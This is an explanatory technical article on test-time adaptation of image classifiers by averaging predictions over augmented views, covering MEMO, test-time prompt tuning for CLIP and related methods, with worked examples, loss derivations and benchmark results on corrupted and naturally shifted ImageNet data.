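# Averaging augmented views of an image for test-time adaptation: compute cost and limits under corruption

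## What does it mean to adapt a model with many views of one image?

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model, or its predictions, while the model is in use, with only unlabelled test data. In image classification, one family of methods makes several dozen altered copies of each test image, called views, and runs the model on all of them. These methods then either average the predictions or train the model briefly on that average.

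Suppose a classifier trained on clean photographs is given a picture of a dog taken in a dim room. The picture is covered in fine grain, the Gaussian noise that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, associate with low light. A person still recognises the dog, but the classifier may well answer "fox". In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) consider this setting, in which a model must classify a single unlabelled image immediately, and they place no special requirements on how the model was trained. They illustrate it with a photograph with noise at the third of five strengths, where even a model trained to withstand damaged images loses much of its accuracy and confidence. According to *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise also begins to visibly lower the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model, at that strength.

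### Two kinds of unfamiliar image

The dim photograph is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. One kind of shift is corruption, which is damage to the whole image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Another is natural shift, in which the kind of image changes but the image isn't damaged. For example, the dog may be half hidden in an odd scene, or it may be a plush toy or a line drawing.

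Corruption lowers accuracy much more than natural shift does. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one common version of CLIP had 66.72% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy averaged 57.20% over four natural-shift datasets and was 25.51% on corrupted ImageNet images.

Five test sets recur in this literature:

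- **ImageNet-C** applies 15 corruptions, each at 5 severities, to ImageNet's validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich group them into noise, blur, weather and digital damage.
- **CIFAR-10-C** applies the same scheme to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels square and fall into 10 categories.
- **CIFAR-100-C** does likewise for CIFAR-100, with 100 categories.
- **ImageNet-A** holds 7,500 unmodified but difficult photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
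- **ImageNet-R** holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions in 200 classes, collected by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

ImageNet-A excludes every candidate photograph for which ResNet-50 classified any of ten crops correctly. This selection removed the easy gains from cropping for ResNet-50, but not necessarily for a different model, such as CLIP. People can still recognize most of the remaining photographs, with human accuracy estimated at about 90%.

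Results on ImageNet-C often come as a mean corruption error, or mCE, in place of an accuracy. For each corruption $c$, one adds up the model's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the reference:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that its error rate is 76.7%.

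There is some evidence, at least for blur, that performance on artificially corrupted images reflects performance on real photographs. The paper that introduced ImageNet-R also reports results on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and performance on artificial blur tracked performance on these.

### Scores, probabilities and entropy

A classifier's raw output is one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

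$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how sharply the probabilities favour the highest logit. Entropy measures how spread out the result is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and for three classes it cannot exceed about 1.10, the value when all three are equally likely. Let the logits for the dim photograph be 2 for dog, 1 for fox and 0 for cat:

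| Temperature | Dog | Fox | Cat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

Dog has the highest probability in every row, because the temperature changes the model's confidence but not the order of the classes within a single prediction. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of dog approaches one. The temperature can still change the answer when several predictions are averaged, because one confident prediction for a class may outweigh two less confident predictions for another.

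Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If dog and cat swapped places in the table, every entropy would stay the same. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) point out in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* that entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which class they favour.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Much of the recent work on views uses CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, pulls together the vectors of each image and its own text, and pushes apart the vectors of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched combinations.

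To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes each class name into a short phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, called the class prototype, and the image encoder turns the image into another vector. CLIP picks the class whose prototype points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector, as measured by cosine similarity. It needs no training on those specific classes. Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

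CLIP converts the similarities to logits by dividing them by a temperature learned in training. The learned temperature is small, so this is equivalent to multiplying by a large number, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. If the dim photograph has similarities of 0.27 to dog, 0.26 to fox and 0.25 to cat, the logits at the cap are 27, 26 and 25. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as in the middle row of the table. A similarity gap of 0.01 makes dog 2.7 times as probable as fox, so a small shift in the image vector, from noise or an unlucky crop, can change the answer.

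### Making the views

The simplest views are random crops and flips. A random resized crop cuts a box out of the image and resizes it to the model's input size, and a flip mirrors the image left to right. Sukumar and Thayasiyam use boxes that cover anywhere from 8% to 100% of the image, with all sizes equally likely, so about half of the crops leave out at least 46% of it. In a photo of a dog on a carpet, some crops will frame the dog closely and some will show only carpet.

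AugMix makes views by a different route. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed it for training robust classifiers, and test-time methods later borrowed its way of altering images. The procedure has three stages:

1. Start three separate chains from the original image. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels).
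2. Blend the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_i$ that add up to one.
3. Blend that mixture with the original, using a further random weight $m$ between zero and one.

In symbols, with $x$ for the original image:

$$x_{\text{AugMix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Long chains of operations soon make an image unrecognizable. AugMix blends the augmented images with the original, which by default makes up half of the mixture on average, so the results vary but stay close to the original. AugMix also excludes every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast, brightness and sharpness, and uses no noise or blur. The benchmark's corruptions are therefore new to a model trained with AugMix.

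Crops, flips and AugMix are positive augmentations, which should leave the object recognisable so that the copy has the same label as the original. A negative augmentation deliberately destroys the object but keeps other features of the image, such as its noise. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) creates negative augmentations by cutting up a batch of images and shuffling the pieces into new pictures.

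Because of the "should" in the definition of positive augmentation, a crop of a dog photo that shows only carpet still counts as a view of the dog, and the methods need a way to handle such crops.

### The common recipe

Sukumar and Thayasiyam describe a sequence that several of the best-known methods for CLIP share:

1. **Make views.** Typically there are 64.
2. **Score them.** The usual score is the entropy of the model's prediction on each view.
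3. **Select some.** A confidence filter keeps the views with the lowest entropy, often the lowest 10%, which leaves six out of 64.
4. **Combine them.** The mean of the class probabilities over the remaining views is the averaged prediction.

Three views of the dim photograph illustrate the steps. In this example, the whole picture gives the middle row of the earlier table, with an entropy of 0.83, and a close crop of the dog's head gives the top row, with an entropy of 0.44. A crop of the carpet gives class probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, which have almost the maximum entropy. If the filter keeps the two views with the lowest entropy, it discards the carpet, and the average probability for dog is 0.77, compared with 0.63 for all three views. The filter works here because the prediction for the carpet is uncertain. But Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that a small crop of background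 can also receive a confident prediction, and the filter would then keep it over a view that contains the object.

Some methods add a gradient step that adjusts some of the model's parameters to lower the entropy of the averaged prediction, and then classify the original image with the adjusted model. Episodic adaptation resets the model to its initial state after each image or batch, so one bad update cannot affect later predictions. Online adaptation keeps the changes, which lets the model learn from a long run of similar images but also lets errors accumulate. Someone with a single noisy photograph has no stream of images to learn from and can only adapt episodically.

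### From multi-crop evaluation to ZERO

Averaging is the oldest part of the method. Multi-crop evaluation, in which a classifier's predictions are averaged over several crops, was established well before 2021. That year, Zhang and colleagues introduced MEMO (marginal entropy minimization with one test point), which uses the average as a training signal and updates the whole network. MEMO keeps all its views. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) added the scoring and selecting steps in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced test-time prompt tuning for CLIP. This method makes 63 random crops, adds the original image, filters the 64 views by confidence, and tunes only the vectors that stand for the words "a photo of a".

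Two years later, *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, by Farina, Franchi and colleagues, introduced ZERO, which again uses no gradient step. ZERO keeps the crops and the filter, sets the temperature to zero and combines the remaining predictions, which amounts to a vote among the confident views. This is roughly multi-crop evaluation with a filter added.

The abbreviation "TTA" means different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues use it for test-time augmentation, by which they mean answering with the mean prediction over all views and leaving the model unchanged. Farina and colleagues use it for test-time adaptation and write "TTAug" for augmentation. "TTA" in a results table can therefore refer to the simple averaging baseline or to the whole field that tries to beat it.

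With 63 augmented copies beside the original, the image encoder has to process 64 images to classify one, and a gradient step adds further work. Averaging over these views can help when one crop misses the dog and another shows it clearly. But every crop, flip and AugMix version of a noisy photograph comes from the same noisy pixels. Deng and colleagues argue that averaging therefore leaves the corruption in place, and can even strengthen a model's tendency to assign damaged images to a few favoured classes. Zhang and colleagues, however, report higher accuracy on ImageNet-C after adapting to AugMix views. The two findings are compatible, since a method may correct some errors on noisy images without removing the effect of the noise.

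## How does MEMO adapt a whole network to one image?

MEMO trains a network for one step on the image it is about to classify. The image has no label, so Zhang and colleagues use the network's average prediction over augmented views of the image instead. The step adjusts the network to make that average more confident, and the average can be highly confident only if the views confidently favour the same class.

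### The algorithm

The inputs are a network with trained parameters $\theta$, a test image $x$, a number of views $B$ and a learning rate $\eta$. The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Draw $B$ random AugMix alterations and apply each to $x$, which gives the views $x_1, \dots, x_B$.
2. Run the network on every view and average the class probabilities:
$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid x_i)$$
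3. Compute the marginal entropy, which is the entropy of this average:
$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)$$
4. Take one gradient step on all the parameters to lower it. With plain gradient descent, this is $\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$.
5. Classify the original image $x$ with the new parameters $\theta'$.
6. Restore $\theta$ before the next image arrives.

MEMO differs from plain averaging in its fifth step, where the network makes its final prediction on the unaltered image. The distorted views affect that prediction only through the network's parameters. In plain averaging, the prediction is $\bar p$ itself, so every distorted view contributes to it directly.

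Zhang and colleagues used 64 views and a learning rate of 0.00025 for ResNet-50, and at these settings their implementation took almost a second per image. For the smaller ResNet-26, they used 32 views and a learning rate of 0.005. They chose such settings on four corruptions that the benchmarks reserve for validation, then applied them to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A without further tuning. One gradient step was enough to improve performance. They also tried skipping the update when the marginal entropy was below half its maximum, but this gave slightly worse results on the validation corruptions.

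### Why the loss is the entropy of the average

A simpler loss would be the average of the per-view entropies:

$$\ell_{\text{view}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

The difference is whether one averages before or after taking the entropy. Suppose there are two classes, and the model predicts probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for one view and 0.01 and 0.99 for another. Each prediction is very confident, with an entropy of only 0.056. But their average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two classes.

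| View 1 | View 2 | Average | Marginal entropy | Mean of view entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The mean of the view entropies is equally low in the first and third rows, although the views contradict each other in the first and agree in the third. The marginal entropy is low only in the third row, but it is equally high whether two confident views contradict each other or both views are undecided.

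Sukumar and Thayasiyam use a classical identity to separate the two contributions:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + D(p_1, \dots, p_B)$$

The term $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the predictions differ. It is zero when all views get the same probabilities, and 0.637 in the first row of the table. In AugMix, the training method that MEMO takes its views from, Hendrycks and colleagues penalize this divergence between the predictions for an image and two AugMix versions of it, in addition to using the usual loss on the correct label. MEMO has no label, so its loss includes only disagreement and uncertainty.

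The gradient of this loss pushes predictions towards the class with the higher average probability. In the first row the two classes are tied, so the gradient is zero and the step would change nothing. If the second view had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 instead, the averages would be 0.505 and 0.495. The gradient would then push both views towards the first class, even though the second view assigns that class a probability of only 2%. Under the mean of the view entropies, each view would move further towards its own most probable class.

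With more than two classes, lowering the marginal entropy does not always bring the views closer together. Sukumar and Thayasiyam built an example with three views and four classes in which a small step lowered the marginal entropy from 1.0714 to 1.0699 but raised the disagreement from 0.3709 to 0.3714. If the marginal entropy reached zero, both terms would also be zero, but a single step usually ends far from zero.

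### Adapting batch normalisation to one image

MEMO includes a second form of adaptation, which uses no gradient. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of the network's activations and divide by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values on a standard scale. After training, these layers use a fixed mean and variance from the training images. Noise or blur can shift the activations so that the fixed values no longer bring them to the standard scale.

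Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, corrected for this by mixing in statistics from the test images. With $\nu$ for either the mean or the variance of a channel, and $n$ for the number of test images, the layer uses

$$\nu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\nu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\nu_{\text{test}}$$

$N$ sets how many images the training statistics count for. MEMO uses $n = 1$ and $N = 16$, so the training statistics have a weight of 16/17, or about 94%, and the test image has the remaining 6%. If a channel's mean was 0.5 in training and is 2.2 on a noisy photograph, the layer subtracts 0.6.

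A single image can supply these statistics because each channel has a value at many positions in the image. But the estimate is unreliable, so the training statistics keep most of the weight. When Schneider and colleagues discarded the training statistics, they needed about eight images to do better than the unadapted network. With $N = 16$, adapting to one image lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 71.4. Using every image with the same corruption and severity lowered it to 62.2.

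The benefit depends on the network's design and training data. Schneider and colleagues adapted two versions of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, to many images at once. The version trained only on ImageNet improved from an mCE of 66.6 to 56.7, while the version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6.

Zhang and colleagues apply the single-image version by default to networks with batch-normalisation layers. The network then uses the mixed statistics for both the views and the final prediction. The technique does not apply to their ResNet-26, which has a different kind of normalisation. They also turn it off for a ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pretraining, because on its own it raised that network's error on ImageNet-A from 54.9% to 58.9%.

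### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on networks of the time, including RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Test set | Network | Unadapted | Plain averaging | Single-image normalisation | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 9.2 | 7.3 | – | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
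| ImageNet-R | RVT*-small | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet-A | RVT*-small | 73.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNeXt-101 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pretraining | 54.9 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 43.2 |

On CIFAR-10, whose test images resemble the training images, the gradient step did not improve on plain averaging. Both methods did better than test-time training, an earlier technique that also adapts to single images but needs a specially trained network. Test-time training reduced that network's error from 8.1% to 7.9%.

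MEMO's clearest advantage was on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. It lowered RVT*-small's error by 8.5 points, compared with 3.3 for plain averaging. It lowered ResNet-50's error by 5.1 points, but single-image normalisation alone lowered it by 2.8, and on ImageNet-C normalisation achieved an even larger share of MEMO's gain. Zhang and colleagues report results for adding plain averaging or normalisation to each network, but not both together, so their comparison of MEMO with plain averaging doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient step. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested that step in 2026 and found that it improved the averaged prediction in none of 54 configurations.

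Zhang and colleagues tested six networks on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, including two ResNet-50s trained to be more robust. Plain averaging had lower error than MEMO on four of the networks. MEMO had lower error on the other two, by half a point on one of the robust ResNet-50s and by 5.9 points on a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MEMO may work especially well with large-scale pretraining, but their evidence for this comes from a single network.

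Methods that adapt using many test images have an advantage when those images share a visible property. Tent, for example, lowers the entropy of predictions on batches of test images and usually updates only the parameters of the normalisation layers. With batches of 64 and no resets, Tent reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 57.7%, slightly below MEMO's 58.8%. But on ImageNet-A it raised the error of RVT*-small from 73.9% to 82.1%. The photographs in ImageNet-A are difficult for many different reasons, so adapting to one batch does little to help with the next.

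### Which parts of the loss matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agreement between views or confidence produces the gain by replacing the marginal entropy with each of two other losses. The first, the mean entropy of the views' predictions, rewards confidence but not agreement. They intended the second, the cross-entropy between every pair of views, to test agreement without confidence. In a supplementary experiment, they minimised the entropy of the prediction on the original image alone. The table shows the error rates in percent.

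| Loss | CIFAR-10, ResNet-26 | ImageNet-R, RVT*-small | ImageNet-A, RVT*-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 9.2 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Marginal entropy (MEMO) | 7.3 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Mean of view entropies | 7.6 | 44.2 | 69.7 |
| Pairwise cross-entropy | 7.6 | – | – |
| Entropy of the original image, no views | – | 50.9 | 74.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both agreement and confidence are important, but the differences are small and they report no error bars. On ImageNet-R, using the mean of the view entropies achieved 8.1 of MEMO's 8.5 points, so the explicit reward for agreement added only 0.4 points. It added nothing on ImageNet-A. One possible reason is that all views pass through the same parameters, so a step that makes the prediction for each view more confident may also bring the predictions closer together.

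The pairwise loss also rewards confidence, so it doesn't test agreement alone. When two views give identical predictions, their cross-entropy equals the entropy of that prediction, which is 0.693 if both are split evenly between two classes and 0.056 if both give 99% to the same class.

Removing the views made a much larger difference. On ImageNet-R, entropy minimisation on the original image gave an error of 50.9%, barely better than the 51.1% from single-image normalisation alone. Removing the views mattered less for ResNet-50, where the error was 61.1% with normalisation, 60.0% with entropy minimisation without views and 58.8% with MEMO. The version without views was a form of Tent with a batch of one image. If it updated only the normalisation parameters, as Tent usually does, some of the gap may arise because MEMO updates the whole network.

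The kind of view mattered less in these tests. Replacing AugMix with random crops and flips changed the error on CIFAR-10 from 7.3% to 7.2%. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, AugMix had a lower average error, 19.6% compared with 20.2%.

### When the views agree on the wrong class

MEMO relies on the assumption that confident, consistent predictions tend to be correct. Predictions should be consistent because every view shows the same object. To justify favoring confidence, Zhang and colleagues use an older idea from semi-supervised learning, that the true boundaries between classes run through regions where few images lie. If so, an uncertain prediction is a sign that the network's boundary is in the wrong place.

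Some evidence for the assumption comes from comparing whole models. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 ImageNet models on images and on rotated or greyscale copies of them. They scored each pair of image and copy as zero if the model predicted different classes, and otherwise as the geometric mean of its two confidences. Models with higher scores were also more accurate, including on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures agreement without regard to confidence, tracked accuracy well on ImageNet's own validation images but poorly on ImageNet-R.

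This correlation shows that better models are more consistent, but not that making one model more consistent on one image will make its answer correct. Suppose the noise in the dim photograph of the dog leads the network to give fox a probability of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three views, with the rest going to dog. The average for fox is 0.8, and the marginal entropy is 0.50. If the step raises the average to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33, so the loss improves even though the network has become more confident in the wrong answer.

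Farina and colleagues proved that, for CLIP with adjustable prompts, minimising the marginal entropy leaves the top class of the averaged prediction unchanged under fairly loose conditions on the confidence and the size of the update. Their experiments on ImageNet and four natural-shift datasets supported this. If the same holds for MEMO, its update helps mainly when the network misclassifies the original image but the average over the views is right. The update can also hurt by pulling a correct prediction on the original towards a wrong average.

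In Sukumar and Thayasiyam's tests, CLIP classified at least one view correctly in 49% to 73% of the cases where the averaged prediction was wrong, depending on the dataset.

### Why MEMO resets the network

MEMO resets the network after each image, but Zhang and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments without the reset, so that changes carried over between images. The network then tended to predict the same label with maximal confidence for every image. Such a network always has a marginal entropy of zero, the lowest possible loss, but is useless as a classifier. They suggested that updating only the batch-normalisation parameters, or penalising large departures from the original network, might prevent this collapse.

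Later work found the same collapse in other methods that minimise entropy online. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, observed it especially under severe corruption, in networks without batch normalisation. The gradients often grew suddenly and then shrank as the collapse set in, which suggests that a few noisy images with very large gradients can disrupt the adaptation. *CAMA* (2026) traces the collapse in models such as CLIP to the image vectors, which corruption compresses into a narrower region. This biases the predictions towards some classes, and entropy minimisation amplifies the bias until all predictions fall on one class.

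## How does test-time prompt tuning adapt CLIP?

Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, applies MEMO's loss to CLIP but leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. It adjusts only the prompt, the words "a photo of a" that come before each class name. The text encoder receives these words as four vectors, and TPT shifts the vectors slightly for each test image. The new vectors don't have to match any real words.

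### Why change the prompt and not the encoders?

Earlier prompt tuning needed labelled images. CoOp, for example, learns one prompt for a whole dataset from a few labelled images per class, and that prompt can work badly on other data. Shu and colleagues found that one version of CLIP classified 61.75% of flower photographs correctly with the standard prompt, but only 33.41% with a prompt CoOp had learned from pictures of textures. TPT starts from the standard prompt and adapts it to one image at a time, without labels.

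Shu and colleagues don't change CLIP's encoders because earlier research had found that fine-tuning can distort the features a model learned in training and make it less robust. A prompt is part of the model's input, so changing it doesn't affect those features. To test this choice, they adjusted either the whole of CLIP, its text encoder, its image encoder or the prompt, using AugMix views and no confidence filter, as in MEMO. They tuned the learning rate and number of steps separately for each option. Adjusting the prompt improved accuracy the most, and adjusting the image encoder gave the worst result.

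That experiment covered only natural distribution shifts. A new prompt moves the class prototypes but not the image vector, so it doesn't correct an image vector that noise has displaced.

### One image, step by step

Let $u = (u_1, u_2, u_3, u_4)$ be the prompt vectors and $x_0$ the test image. With the settings of Shu and colleagues, TPT proceeds as follows:

1. **Make views.** Cut 63 random resized crops from the image, which gives 64 views $x_0, \dots, x_{63}$ including the original.
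2. **Compute the vectors.** The image encoder turns each view into a vector $v_i$. The text encoder turns the prompt and each class name $c$ into a class prototype:
$$t_c(u) = E_{\text{text}}(u_1, u_2, u_3, u_4, c)$$
3. **Classify every view.** With CLIP's learned temperature $\tau$, the class probabilities for view $i$ are
$$p_i(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(t_c(u), v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(t_k(u), v_i)/\tau\big)}$$
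4. **Filter.** Keep the set $S$ of the six views (10%) with the lowest entropy.
5. **Average and compute the loss.** As in MEMO, the loss $\ell(u)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which here covers only the six remaining views:
$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(c)$$
6. **Take one gradient step.** Adjust the four prompt vectors to lower the loss, which gives a new prompt $u'$. With plain gradient descent, $u' = u - \eta\,\nabla_u\,\ell(u)$.
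7. **Classify the original image.** Compute new prototypes and choose the class with the highest $\cos(t_c(u'), v_0)$.
8. **Reset.** Restore "a photo of a" before the next image.

TPT always makes its final prediction from the original image, even if the filter removed that image in the fourth step. The update doesn't change the image's vector $v_0$, so the image encoder doesn't have to run again. But the text encoder has to run again once for each class, and the gradient has to pass back through it, so TPT takes a lot of time and memory.

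In the common ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, TPT adjusts four prompt vectors of 512 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers in a model with about 150 million parameters. Shu and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005. AdamW rescales the gradient, so its first step moves each number by about 0.005, almost regardless of the gradient's size. The prompt therefore changes about as much for an image whose views already agree as for one whose views conflict.

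In tests, a second step added only about 0.4 points of accuracy. Accuracy rose with the number of views up to about 64, but eight views were enough to gain over two points.

### How a new prompt changes the answer

The gradient of the loss shows what the step tries to do. If $z_{i,c}$ is the logit of class $c$ for view $i$, the direction that lowers the loss is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{i,c}} = \frac{p_i(c)}{|S|}\Big(\log \bar p(c) - \sum_k p_i(k)\log \bar p(k)\Big)$$

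The expression in brackets is positive for classes with high probability in the averaged prediction and negative for the others. For the dim photograph of the dog, the filter kept the whole picture and the close crop of the head. Their averaged prediction is 0.766 for dog, 0.181 for fox and 0.053 for cat. For the whole picture, the formula gives +0.197 for dog, −0.104 for fox and −0.094 for cat, so the step pushes the prediction towards dog and away from both fox and cat.

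TPT can change these logits only by moving the prototypes. Each logit is a scaled similarity between an image vector and a prototype, so the step has to turn the dog prototype towards the vectors of the selected views and the other prototypes away from them. All the prototypes depend on the same four prompt vectors, so TPT can't move one without affecting the rest.

The step can correct an error when CLIP classifies the selected views correctly but narrowly misclassifies the original image. Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.262 to dog and 0.264 to fox, while the selected crops are clearly more similar to dog. If the new prompt raises the original's similarity to dog by 0.002 and lowers its similarity to fox by 0.001, the prediction changes from fox to dog.

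The same mechanism reinforces a mistake if the selected views favour the wrong class. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which TPT misclassifies an image as a petunia with high confidence and low entropy.

### Changing the views or the loss

DiffTPT adds generated images to the usual views. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Data Augmentation with Diffusions for Effective Test-time Prompt Tuning*, argue that crops of one photograph are too similar, since they show the same object against the same background. DiffTPT generates 63 new images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that normally works from CLIP's embedding of a text, by giving it CLIP's embedding of the test image instead. It uses these images together with the original and 64 ordinary views.

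A generated image may show the wrong object, and CLIP may still classify it confidently. DiffTPT therefore keeps the 80% of generated images most similar to the test image, then selects the most confident 30% and tunes the prompt for four steps. However, if CLIP's embedding of a noisy dog photo resembles that of a fox, the generator may produce foxes, and the similarity filter may accept them because it uses the same embedding. A follow-up by the same group, *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* (2024), keeps the generated images but tunes an adapter, a small added module, instead of the prompt.

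PromptAlign adds a second term to the loss. As *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it, the method first runs part of ImageNet through CLIP and stores the mean and variance of the internal features. At test time, it tunes the prompts so that the test image's features also match these stored values. Text prompts cannot change image features, so PromptAlign also adds tunable vectors to the image encoder. It starts from prompts that MaPLe learned from labelled ImageNet images, which gives it an advantage over TPT before adaptation begins.

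Matching ImageNet makes sense only if the test images are expected to resemble it. Song and colleagues found that the alignment helped on variants of ImageNet but improved accuracy little, or lowered it, on other datasets.

C-TPT and A-TPT address calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on 100 images and classifies 70 correctly, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps across confidence levels. TPT's loss rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct, so it can worsen calibration.

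Both methods add a term that spreads out the class prototypes. *C-TPT* (2024) increases their overall dispersion, and also lowers the calibration error when combined with PromptAlign. *A-TPT* (2025) maximises the smallest angle between any two prototypes. This is stricter, because prototypes can be dispersed on average while those of two similar dog breeds still point in almost the same direction.

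### Shifting the prototypes directly

Since a new prompt affects the prediction only by moving the prototypes, one can also move the prototypes themselves. Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Just Shift It*, do this in a method called Test-Time Prototype Shifting, or TPS. It computes the prototypes $t_c$ once, stores them, and gives each class its own shift vector $s_c$, which starts at zero:

$$t'_c = \frac{t_c + s_c}{\lVert t_c + s_c \rVert}$$

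The division restores the prototype to length one. The other steps follow TPT: 64 views, a 10% filter, one gradient step on the marginal entropy, and a prediction on the original image. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, TPS adjusts 512,000 numbers, 250 times as many as TPT, but it needs much less compute because the gradient doesn't pass through the text encoder.

Storing the prototypes also makes it easy to start from better ones. Sui and colleagues average prototypes from 80 prompt templates and from descriptions of each class written by GPT-4. Over four natural-shift datasets, these improved prototypes account for much of TPS's advantage:

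| Starting prototypes | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 57.20% | 61.59% |
| Templates and GPT-4 descriptions | 59.88% | 64.15% |

The shift adds about 4.3 points in both rows. Sui and colleagues compare the 64.15% with TPT's 60.81%, which is a lead of 3.3 points. The lead is only 0.8 points when both methods use the same plain prompt.

Multiplying each prototype entry by a learned factor, instead of shifting it, gave 61.12%. Combining the two barely improved on the shift alone. A more flexible transformation with many more parameters gave only 0.28%.

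### How accurate are these methods today?

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods in a shared codebase called TTABC. The table shows their accuracy in percent with CLIP ViT-B/16. The natural shifts include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (newly collected ordinary photographs) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings). The last column gives the average accuracy on ten other datasets, many of which require finer distinctions, such as between aircraft models or pet breeds.

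| Method | V2 | A | R | Sketch | Natural-shift average | Fine-grained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 60.86 | 47.87 | 73.98 | 46.08 | 57.20 | 63.76 |
| TPT | 63.06 | 52.12 | 76.52 | 47.94 | 59.91 | 64.99 |
| DiffTPT | 61.93 | 50.87 | 76.33 | 47.36 | 59.12 | 65.08 |
| PromptAlign | 63.16 | 53.53 | 78.46 | 48.50 | 60.91 | 64.70 |
| C-TPT | 60.04 | 46.81 | 71.66 | 43.97 | 55.62 | 62.67 |
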